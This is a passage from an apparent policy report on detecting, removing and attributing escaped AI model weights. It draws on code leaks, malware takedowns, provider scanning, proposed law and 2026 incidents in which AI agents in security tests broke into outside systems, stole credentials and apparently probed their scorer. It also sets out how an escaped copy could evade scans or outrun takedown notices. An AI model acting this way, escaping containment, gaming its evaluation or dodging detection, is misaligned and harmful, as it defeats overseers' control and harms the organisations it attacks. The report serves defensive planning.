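The largest of the three cases involved source code, not weights. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that on 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its harness for programming work. A debugging file of about 60 megabytes in a public software package let anyone reconstruct 512,000 lines of code. Users copied the code to GitHub within hours, and Anthropic sent takedown notices. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), GitHub applied the same rule as in the LLaMA case and disabled the whole network of more than 8,100 repositories.

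That figure overstates the number of leaked copies, because many of the disabled repositories were legitimate forks of a Claude Code repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours, Jenkins writes, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the rest. If the shorter list was accurate, only about 1 percent of the disabled repositories contained the leaked code. Several accounts still treat the figure as a count of leaked copies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, for example, repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic got more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" removed.

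Comparing the repositories' contents would have prevented most of this error by separating the leaked code from the public code. GitHub had relied instead on how the repositories were related and on Anthropic's statement that most of them infringed. Checksums and fingerprints could do the same for model weights as a content comparison does for code. However, a developer that sent notices based on a fingerprint alone would still affect some innocent customers, given the error rates of the published tests.

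Better identification would not have stopped the rewritten versions. A developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the leaked program in another programming language, and published the result as Claw-Code before the takedowns took effect. It was still online a month later. Freire thinks that Anthropic could demand its removal if it copied protected expression, but not if it copied only ideas and functions. Proving that it copied protected expression is harder than showing that a file is identical. Some exact copies also survived on Gitlawb, a decentralised platform that publicly refused to take them down.

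For a model, the closest equivalent to rewriting the code would be training a successor from scratch on the copy's answers. That would cost much more than translating half a million lines of code, so rewriting is probably a smaller problem for weights. Gitlawb's refusal is more directly relevant, since a host that ignores notices about code can also ignore notices about weights.

### Malware that everyone wanted to remove

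Attempts to clean up malware have a longer record, and the conditions for them were favourable. Security companies knew the signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise a malicious program. Software companies, police and internet registries worked together, and hardly any owner of an infected computer wanted to keep the infection.

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Infected machines looked for instructions at a list of internet addresses that changed every day. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, and a coalition that included Microsoft registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The infected machines then contacted a sinkhole, a server that gave no instructions and recorded which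 machines had contacted it.

This cut most of the machines off from the worm's authors in 2009, but it didn't clean them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to track infections in 62 countries. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37 percent a year after its peak. If that rate held, one million infections would take about five years to fall to 100,000 and almost 30 years to fall to one.

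Several countries had set up national centres that passed lists of infected customers to internet providers and helped people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker infections declined no faster in those countries than elsewhere (p = 0.54 for the difference). The providers may have ignored Conficker because its creators had already lost control of it. Two North American providers that did notify customers said some repeatedly ignored the messages and others were soon reinfected. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on.

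A later operation involved more police but also left many computers infected. In late 2016, after more than four years of preparation, an international group shut down Avalanche, a network of servers that criminals used to distribute more than twenty families of malware. The authorities seized 39 servers, and hosting companies took another 221 offline after abuse notifications, according to INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation*. A year later, 55 percent of the originally infected computers were still infected, International Finance reported, and the German authorities extended their sinkhole for another year.

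At that point the same partners moved against Andromeda, a related botnet (a network of infected computers under one controller). Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017) reports that authorities seized or shut down seven control servers in six countries and used court orders to redirect 1,500 domains to the sinkhole. Machines at about two million internet addresses contacted it within 48 hours. The number of infected machines could be quite different, because one machine can use several addresses and several machines can share one.

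These operations did much more good than the number of remaining infections suggests, because an infected machine that reaches only a sinkhole gets no new orders. The defenders could therefore limit the harm without finding and cleaning every computer. Cutting off orders would not stop an escaped AI system if each copy could decide for itself what to do next.

### Would an escaped copy be easier to remove?

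The size of a large model helps defenders. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, some 17,000 times the size of the file that exposed Claude Code. Running it takes several data-centre processors, whereas Conficker ran on any unpatched home computer. A copy of a large model could therefore run in far fewer places, many of them owned by companies with billing records and staff who handle complaints. This makes the Avalanche case, in which hosting companies took 221 servers offline, a more encouraging precedent than Conficker, where customers ignored letters about the infection.

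But this applies only to running copies. A terabyte fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a stored copy doesn't need scarce processors. After a successful takedown, an accomplice or another copy could restart the model elsewhere, much as people re-uploaded WizardLM 2 after Microsoft deleted it.

An escaped copy could also react to a takedown, much as Conficker's creators did. The worm at first tried 250 new addresses a day. After the coalition began blocking these, two small mistakes in March 2009 let the creators update part of the network to a version that generated 50,000 a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. This made the defenders' work much harder, although the creators eventually abandoned the network.

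Takedown procedures often give a warning, and an AI system might respond to it within hours. GitHub published Meta's notice the day after its date. GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* gives users who choose to change the disputed material about one business day to do so before GitHub disables the repository. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, so a copy that learned of a notice in the morning could be on another server by lunchtime, if it had already arranged one. To prevent this, hosts would have to cut off the machine before notifying the customer. They already do this in some abuse cases, but a copyright notice does not require it.

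Removing only some copies is also worth less when the rest can copy themselves again. If the developer has a 95 percent chance of removing each of ten copies, independently of the others, the chance of removing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With 97 copies, the number of repositories on Anthropic's shorter list, it is below 1 percent. Independence is a crude assumption, since one cooperative host might hold most of the copies and one defiant host the rest. Removing nine copies out of ten would still deprive the system of most of its processors and force it to find money and new accounts while people are looking for it.

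An escaped copy would probably be easier to remove than Conficker while it ran on a few large hosts and had not detected that anyone had found it. It would be harder to remove once it had stored backups with people or platforms that ignore notices. A fingerprint helps most in the first situation, where someone can use it to persuade a willing host to act quickly against the right customer. Someone must first find that customer, and the hosts are in the best position to look.

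## Scanning by compute providers

Companies that rent out processors know a lot about their customers but little about what those customers run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what information providers collect, based on their privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the provider normally have it? | What it could reveal about an escaped copy |
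|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses, log-in times | Yes, though customers can fake much of it | Who claims to be renting the machine, and which accounts share a card or address |
| Type and number of processors, hours rented | Yes, and customers can hardly falsify it | Whether the machine is large enough to run the model |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Roughly what kind of work is running |
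| How busy each processor and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, in more detail |
| Code, data and weights | No, by design | Which model is running |

Only the last row identifies a model, but the hardware row helps narrow the search. The eight Nvidia H200 processors in one large rented server have about 1.13 terabytes of memory in total, so a one-terabyte model would just fit. A provider looking for a copy of that size could start with customers who rent at least one such server. But many ordinary businesses do, and a compressed copy would need less memory.

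Encryption hides much of what a provider might otherwise scan. If customers encrypt a disk with their own keys, the provider can't read it. The provider can see how much encrypted traffic goes where, but not what it contains. A running model is normally more exposed than a stored one, because the processors need its weights in readable form. Confidential computing removes much of this exposure by using hardware to protect a customer's memory even from the owner of the machine. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to use it, so a provider can't treat its use as a sign of guilt.

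The same hardware might help investigators. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, it could let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing anything else. A provider might then offer confidential machines only to customers who prove that their model is not on a list of missing ones.

### Matching stored files

Cloud companies already scan customers' machines for some unwanted software. Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* describes a service that looks for cryptocurrency miners and other malware on virtual machines, the software-defined computers that customers rent. The service reads a machine's memory from the software layer underneath, when the machine starts and every 30 minutes afterward, and compares it with known checksums and patterns. At least once a day, it copies the disk and checks the programs on it against malware signatures.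 The scans don't interrupt the customer's work, and software inside the machine can't easily interfere with them.

A similar scan for weights would compare stored files with a list of checksums supplied by developers. A checksum of a whole file stops matching if anyone splits or repackages the file. Separate checksums for each weight matrix would still match after repackaging. If the weights themselves had changed, the provider would have to recognise that a file contained model weights and calculate a fingerprint from them. Neither method works on a file that the copy has encrypted.

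Google's service also can't scan confidential machines or disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages. Even on a readable disk, it would miss weights, because it checks executable files and weights are not programs. Google could probably add a check for weights fairly easily.

A harder problem is that the customer controls the scan. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* introduced memory scanning as an opt-in feature. It is now on by default for organisations with a premium security subscription, but they can switch it off, and the findings appear in their own security console. This could catch a copy that had broken into a company's cloud account, but not one that had opened its own account, unless the provider scanned without the customer's consent and acted on the results.

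### Testing a running model

A provider could instead look for a fingerprint while the model runs. Because the provider owns the machine, it could in principle run any test that uses weights or internal activity. But a running model's weights sit mainly in the memory of the AI processors, and Google's documentation describes scans only of the virtual machine's memory and disk. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could not verify which model a customer was running without looking at confidential code or data. Besides the technical obstacle, providers have promised customers not to look.

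A provider can run tests that use only a model's answers without inspecting its memory, but it has to be able to question the model, and the harness may not accept questions from the server's owner. A provider might therefore use a fingerprint only after other evidence had led it to suspect a customer, when it could justify preserving the machine's contents for an examiner.

### Flagging customers without a fingerprint

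A processor's power use, temperature and memory traffic partly reveal what work it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second on nine types of Nvidia processor. They recorded about 1,400 runs of AI training, AI inference and other work, such as video processing and scientific simulation. Without access to weights or data, a classifier trained on these readings was 98.2 percent accurate at detecting whether a processor was training a model.

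The classifier's detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent when training was disguised as something else. The disguises were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and the tested version had not been trained on them. The readings are only useful if nobody has tampered with them. That is a reasonable assumption when the provider controls the hardware and the customer only rents it, but not when the suspect controls the whole machine.

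The result is less useful for finding an escaped copy than the accuracy suggests, because the classifier separates training from everything else. A copy that writes emails or attacks computers is doing inference, as are millions of legitimate users. The method could help if the copy began fine-tuning itself or training a successor, though it would not show which model was involved.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a detector that learns what a customer's declared work looks like in the electric current supplied to the processor, so it doesn't need examples of forbidden work. The detector scores each five-second stretch of current by how much it differs from the declared work. This might expose a copy that had taken over a machine meant for weather forecasting. But if a copy rented a server "to run a language model" and then ran one, its work would match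 its declaration.

Customer records may be more revealing. A new account with an implausible identity, a card that also pays for a dozen other accounts, or a server that suddenly starts scanning strangers' networks would each justify a closer look. Human criminals produce these signs too, but a provider that investigates fraud might find an escaped copy without looking for one.

### Privacy and secret models

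Any scan broad enough to find a copy will also cover many innocent customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the half-minute samples that contained no training. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a provider has to report its findings to a regulator.

They propose limiting checks to the few companies that use very large amounts of computing power, with spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. This protects ordinary customers, and privacy law generally protects personal data more strictly than information about companies. But the limit would probably exempt an escaped copy, which might need only one server. Lowering the threshold far enough to include the copy would also subject universities, small companies and perhaps individuals to checks.

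Providers would also need reference data from the developer, which has its own reasons to be reluctant to share it. A checksum reveals almost nothing about the weights, but a list of checksums would reveal how many unreleased models a company had and when it changed them. A fingerprint can reveal more. The one Yoon and colleagues use has a value for each layer, so anyone who receives it can count the layers. Google and some other large providers develop competing models, and they could compare fingerprints to learn whether the developer built a new model from an older one.

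An escaped copy would gain little from stealing a natural fingerprint, because it already has the weights and can calculate the fingerprint itself if it knows the method. A leak of the secret prompts would do much more harm, because a copy could then filter them out or train away the planted responses, and the developer could not plant new ones in a copy that had already left. Giving providers only checksums and keeping the secret prompts for an examiner who handles individual cases would be safer.

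If providers instead calculated fingerprints of their customers' models and sent them to the developer, the developer would learn about its competitors' secret models. A neutral body could hold both the developer's and the customers' fingerprints and report only the matches, but it would become an attractive target for spies and thieves.

### How much coverage would achieve

The chance of finding a copy is the product of three numbers: the share of possible locations that a scan covers, the share of those that the provider can inspect, and the chance that the test recognises the copy. Suppose that 60 percent of the places where a copy might run are covered, that providers can inspect half of these, and that the test succeeds 90 percent of the time. The chance of finding one copy is

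0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27, or 27 percent.

With these illustrative numbers, a perfect test would raise the chance from 27 to 30 percent, while letting providers inspect every covered location would raise it to 54 percent even with the existing test. This suggests that better fingerprints would help much less than better access, at least until access improves a lot. Scanning every day instead of once wouldn't help much either, because repeated scans can catch a match that an earlier scan missed but still can't inspect encrypted machines.

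The calculation also assumes the copy chooses a location at random. A copy that knew which providers scanned their machines would go elsewhere, or rent a confidential machine from one of them, and its chance of being found could be far below 27 percent.

If there are five copies and scanning has an independent 27 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is about 0.14 percent (0.27⁵), and the chance of finding at least one is about 79 percent (1 − 0.73⁵). Scanning is therefore much better at revealing an escape than at ending it, which requires finding every copy.

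However, copies that work together may not be independent. They might share a payment card, a cryptocurrency wallet or a server that sends them instructions. If investigators find one copy, its billing records or network traffic could lead them to the rest. If finding any copy has a 50 percent chance of exposing all the others, the chance of finding all five rises from 0.14 percent to about 40 percent.

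| Relationship between the five copies | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 79% | 0.14% |
| Finding one exposes the rest half the time | 79% | 40% |
| The scan finds all or none | 27% | 27% |

The last row describes five copies on identical machines at the same provider. The provider can inspect either all of them or none, and copies it can't inspect stay hidden. This dependence makes complete success much more likely than if the copies were independent, but it also makes complete failure more likely.

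*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises investigators to assume that one actor may be splitting work between apparently separate cloud customers. Splitting the work makes each account look smaller, but it also requires more accounts, each with an identity and a way to pay. Payment links are especially useful because they can lead investigators to a machine even if nobody can read its memory. Providers already exchange records with other companies to prevent fraud, so following these links between companies would not require an entirely new system.

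Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists denying access to computing infrastructure among the stronger ways to contain a hostile AI system. He warns that the system might leave dormant clones on other devices and restart when the restrictions end. A copy stored on a private hard drive has no hosting bill and contacts no control server, so providers would have to keep scanning even after shutting down every copy they knew about.

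### Legal duties of providers

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or maintain accounts. These checks would make the links between accounts more reliable. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one of which the government rescinded in January 2025. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. As of December 2026, there was no public sign of a final version.

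Export controls offered another route. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of controls on advanced AI technology, and would not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* reported that once the rescission was official, no American export control would restrict renting computing power through the cloud. A narrower requirement to know one's customers remains. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the government has imposed many of the same conditions through agreements with particular countries and in individual cases.

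Even a general identity requirement might not apply to an escaped copy. Egan and Heim's early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), would set a threshold high enough to exempt customers who do not develop the most advanced models. In 2024, developing those models meant training on tens of thousands of processors, while a copy that needed only to run could rent eight. The proposal's power to suspend a customer's access at any time would be valuable, but someone would have to identify the customer first.

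The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) addresses shutdown directly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) listed it as under deliberation in August. It would apply to companies that meet all of these conditions:

- They operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a system that incorporates one.
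- They offer it to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with their affiliates, they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the weights and activity records, which would help investigators compare a suspected copy with the original.

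The bill counts an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of loss of control, if the system is pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could cover an attempted weight escape before any weights have left the developer's systems. However, the definition excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began during a test. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when the system leaves that environment.

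The bill's main weakness in dealing with a copy that has already escaped is that an order would go to the developer, which can't switch the copy off. A business that only rents out processors would probably not count as operating the model or earning money from it, and the bill would not require that business to scan machines or identify customers. The Secretary would have to review the definition of a covered company every year, so a later rule might extend the definition to compute providers.

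European law also seems to offer little basis for routine scanning. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act covers loss of control. But the code is meant for companies that provide models, not for those that rent out processors. The EU's Digital Services Act rules out a general obligation for hosting companies to monitor what their customers store. It might allow a duty to look for particular missing weights, especially after an official order, but that duty would have to be much narrower than a continuous search of every machine.

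*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments improve information sharing, "including the tracking of compute resources". With a register of large computing clusters, an emergency team would at least know whom to call. The register would increase the 60 percent in the coverage example, but not the share of machines that anyone could inspect. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

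### Shutdown systems in use and proposed

Companies have built ways to stop agents on systems they control. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* described several of them. When OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

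Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage. Of 40 simulated attacks designed for one test, the monitor missed 20 in all ten trials, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. A shutdown system can't respond to an attack that its monitor has missed, so these misses limit what faster shutdown could achieve.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account. It can also block the credentials the agent uses. Like revoking credentials for an inference service, this could stop an escaped harness but not a copy with its own weights and server.

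Only one of the ideas Axios describes would affect chips outside the developer's control. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need better protection against tampering and that countries would have to coordinate to put them in all cutting-edge chips. The licence would presumably belong to the chips' owner, so a copy that rented chips from a licensed provider could keep running until someone identified the machine and withdrew its licence.

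## Establishing which model acted and who is responsible

After an AI system attacks someone, investigators may be able to examine the machine it ran on, or they may have only the traces it left on the victim's machine. Attribution means using this evidence to work out which model acted, whose it was and how it escaped. It involves four questions that need different evidence.

| Question | What a fingerprint can contribute | What else investigators need |
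|---|---|---|
| Which family of models is it from? | A good answer, if they have enough access to the model | Sometimes a label in the surrounding software |
| Which exact version is it? | A partial answer | Checksums, the developer's archive of saved versions |
| Whose copy is it? | Usually nothing | Licences, accounts, payment records |
| How did it get out? | Nothing directly | Network, storage and access logs, interviews |

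If nobody has changed the weights, a checksum identifies the model's version exactly. If someone has changed them, investigators can compare the copy with every version the developer saved and pick the closest. But some fingerprint tests give two models from the same family as high a similarity score as a model and its derivative.

Knowing which version escaped can also help explain the escape. Suppose a developer saved one version on 1 June and another on 8 June, and the copy exactly matches the later one. The copy can't have left before 8 June, so the developer needs to search only the logs from that date onward, in the places that held that version.

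A developer could make a fingerprint identify the licensee by planting different secret prompts in each licensee's copy. This would require a separate round of training for each licensee, and later fine-tuning often erases such marks. It also wouldn't help with a copy taken from the developer's own storage, unless the developer had marked those copies separately too.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

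After its systems were attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026, Hugging Face learned a great deal about the attack before it knew which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent that had apparently used a harness for security research and left more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it could not tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download.

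No fingerprint test could have settled this, because Hugging Face had the attacker's commands but did not have its weights or a model to query. Analysing the commands was also awkward. Commercial AI models refused to help because the material contained real attack code, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own computers.

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. On 19 July an alert led it to investigate what those agents were doing inside its research systems, but it still did not connect them to the attack.

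According to OpenAI, its investigators found the link a day later. They had traced a file used by the agents to an account at an outside company, where the agents had been storing stolen credentials and attack code. The investigators preserved the account's files, found Hugging Face credentials among them and asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package repository.

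Any one of these clues could have misled investigators. Several groups might find the same leaked credentials, and an attacker could plant another company's network name to frame that company. All three clues are much harder to explain away when two companies found them separately. The link also depended on OpenAI preserving the outside account's files before having them removed.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, but it took longer to identify the exact versions. It first named GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second was a research prototype never meant for release. Its August report attributes most of the attack to the prototype, though a GPT-5.6 agent also ran code on one of Hugging Face's production machines.

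The activity inside OpenAI on 19 July involved another internal model. It came from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A fingerprint might have linked it to Astra without being enough to distinguish them. A fingerprint of the weights also could not have shown that the GPT-5.6 agents were running without the safety classifiers OpenAI uses for customers, because classifiers are separate software.

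Investigators needed logs from several places to find out what the agents had done. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face had recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents were using as a base.

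From these logs, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR, whose investigators could read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Logs from outside the developer may therefore be enough to reconstruct an attack but not to explain its purpose. METR's data was also incomplete, missing a small fraction of the messages and actions related to the attack. A shared credential can also make it harder to tell from a system's records which agent did what. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for its package repository, but removed it from new research work on 5 or 6 July, before the attack.

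### Intrusions the victims had not noticed

Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, but the victims of an intrusion do not always notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions that the developer found in its own records. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its security tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three intrusions, which involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

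The transcripts showed which model was involved in each case. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked one company in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had each been involved in one intrusion. The review also found that the models got out because a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside partner that built the test environment, had left the environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access.

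The Mythos 5 case would have been especially hard for the victim to attribute. The model published a malicious package in Python's public package registry, and over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the malicious code stole credentials from it. The model had not known that the company existed. The company would probably have taken this for ordinary malware, and it had no model on which to run a fingerprint test.

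The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later and much wider search, in which Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found a fourth case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. A developer that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence by then.

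Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a news report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

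This kind of attribution depends heavily on the developer, which controls most of the evidence and may be liable for what it finds. On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services in connection with the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web reports that researchers later claimed OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

No weights are known to have escaped in any of these cases, and Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself. The cases are therefore strong evidence that logs are valuable, but they provide almost no evidence about fingerprints. They probably also make logs look more useful than they would be after a weight escape. Anthropic could read what its models had done because they were running on its behalf and every action was recorded. If a copy escaped and ran elsewhere, the developer would have no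 transcripts of what it did there, and the remaining records would belong to hosts, victims and the copy itself. The logs that Hugging Face recovered from the outside machine are the closest precedent. If investigators obtained a machine that also held the weights, a fingerprint would matter much more than it did in 2026.

### Commercial products built on another company's model

In some cases the main question has been which model someone was using. On 19 March 2026 the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a programming model, without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that developed Kimi K2.5, makes the model's weights available for download.

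The clue was the product's internal model name, which Recording Law's *What Model Is Cursor's Composer 2.0?* (2026) gives as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The letters "rl" presumably stand for reinforcement learning, a type of further training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model, while Recording Law credits the wider community.

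The label was more informative than most fingerprint matches would have been, because it suggested both where the model came from and how Cursor had changed it. But a label is much easier to remove than a fingerprint, since an escaped copy, or a person helping it, could rename its files in seconds.

Composer 2 might have been hard to trace with a fingerprint. The Decoder reports that, according to a Cursor employee, only about a quarter of the pretraining came from Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor's further training was about three times the original amount. Among the Llama 2 derivatives that Zhu and colleagues recognised, the most further training was about a third of the original amount. Outsiders could also use Composer 2 only through Cursor's product, so they could not run tests that need the weights.

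Even a certain match would not have shown whether Cursor had permission to use the model. According to Recording Law, Moonshot employees confirmed the model's origin and then deleted their posts. Moonshot's official account settled whose model it was and how Cursor had got it by citing a commercial agreement. Its statement, reproduced by Willison, said that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

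The consequences were mild. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger as saying, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Recording Law adds that the licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products to display the model's name. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5.

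Rakuten AI 3.0, from the Japanese internet company Rakuten, is another commercial model built on someone else's model, DeepSeek V3. Like Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3 is available for anyone to download, so recognising it in a product narrows down the possible sources very little. A match with an unreleased model would narrow them down much more, because the weights must have come, directly or indirectly, from the few places where the developer kept them.

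### What responders can do with the answer

If investigators know the exact version of an escaped copy, the developer can test its own copy of that version and warn potential victims what the escaped one can do. Hugging Face had no such warning in July. However, a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into surrounding systems during the same kind of test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. Tests of the original would therefore be a better guide to what an escaped copy could do than to what it would do under a new harness. Further training could change both.

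Attribution also lets the developer look for the flaw that let the model out. This is probably its most valuable use, because the developer can fix the flaw even if nobody finds the copy. Removing the copy without fixing the flaw could let another escape the same way. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited in the package repository to the software's maker, JFrog, and worked with JFrog to check the fixes, which could also protect JFrog's other customers.

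The model's training may have partly caused the attack. Once OpenAI knew which prototype had driven the attack, it searched that model's training records and found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for breaking out of the limits of their tasks, and that in one training run they broke out more often as training went on. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype and the models derived from it, which it could not have identified from the name of the model family alone.

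Victims and authorities need attribution to know whom to pursue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records and that a congressional subcommittee requested a briefing. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation. Official reporting duties also depend on attribution, since a developer can't report an incident that it doesn't know its model caused.

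Knowing which model acted doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Schneier asks why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. One of his readers replied that prosecutors had proved Morris's intent, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint to the police. A negligence claim wouldn't require proof of intent, so attribution may help a victim seeking compensation more than it helps a prosecutor.

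More than one party can also share responsibility. Anthropic and Irregular both missed the open internet connection, and Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A court's division of the blame could depend on contracts and messages between the companies, which examining the model would not reveal. If a model's weights escaped, others might also be responsible, such as an employee who helped the copy leave or someone who knowingly gave it a server.

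Establishing which model acted and who is responsible does little to stop an escaped copy. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI could then shut down the models because it still controlled them. Someone would still have to find and remove an escaped copy.

Even so, quick attribution can prevent further harm. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, OpenAI's agents were still two days from taking control of a computing cluster. If the two companies had compared their evidence then, and Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's network name, OpenAI might have stopped the tests in time. After a model's weights escape, attribution a few days sooner could prevent a second copy from leaving by the same route.

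## Whether the prospect of being traced deters escape

Quick attribution can limit the harm after an escape. Tracing would be worth more if the expectation of it kept the escape from happening.

Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty for an act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act less likely to bring any gain. Tracing could deter by denial if someone recognises an escaped copy and its host deletes it, because the copy then loses what it gained by leaving. It could also deter by punishment, if prosecutors charge a person who helped the copy. Stronger barriers around the weights also deter by denial, but they don't depend on anyone recognising a copy afterwards.

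A defender has to know who carried out an attack to punish them. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) places attribution at the core of virtually all deterrence, and many writers have considered it the weak point of deterrence in cyberspace. Hackers can route an attack through several countries or leave false clues. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for a large data theft from JPMorgan Chase until the US Justice Department identified the thieves as a criminal gang.

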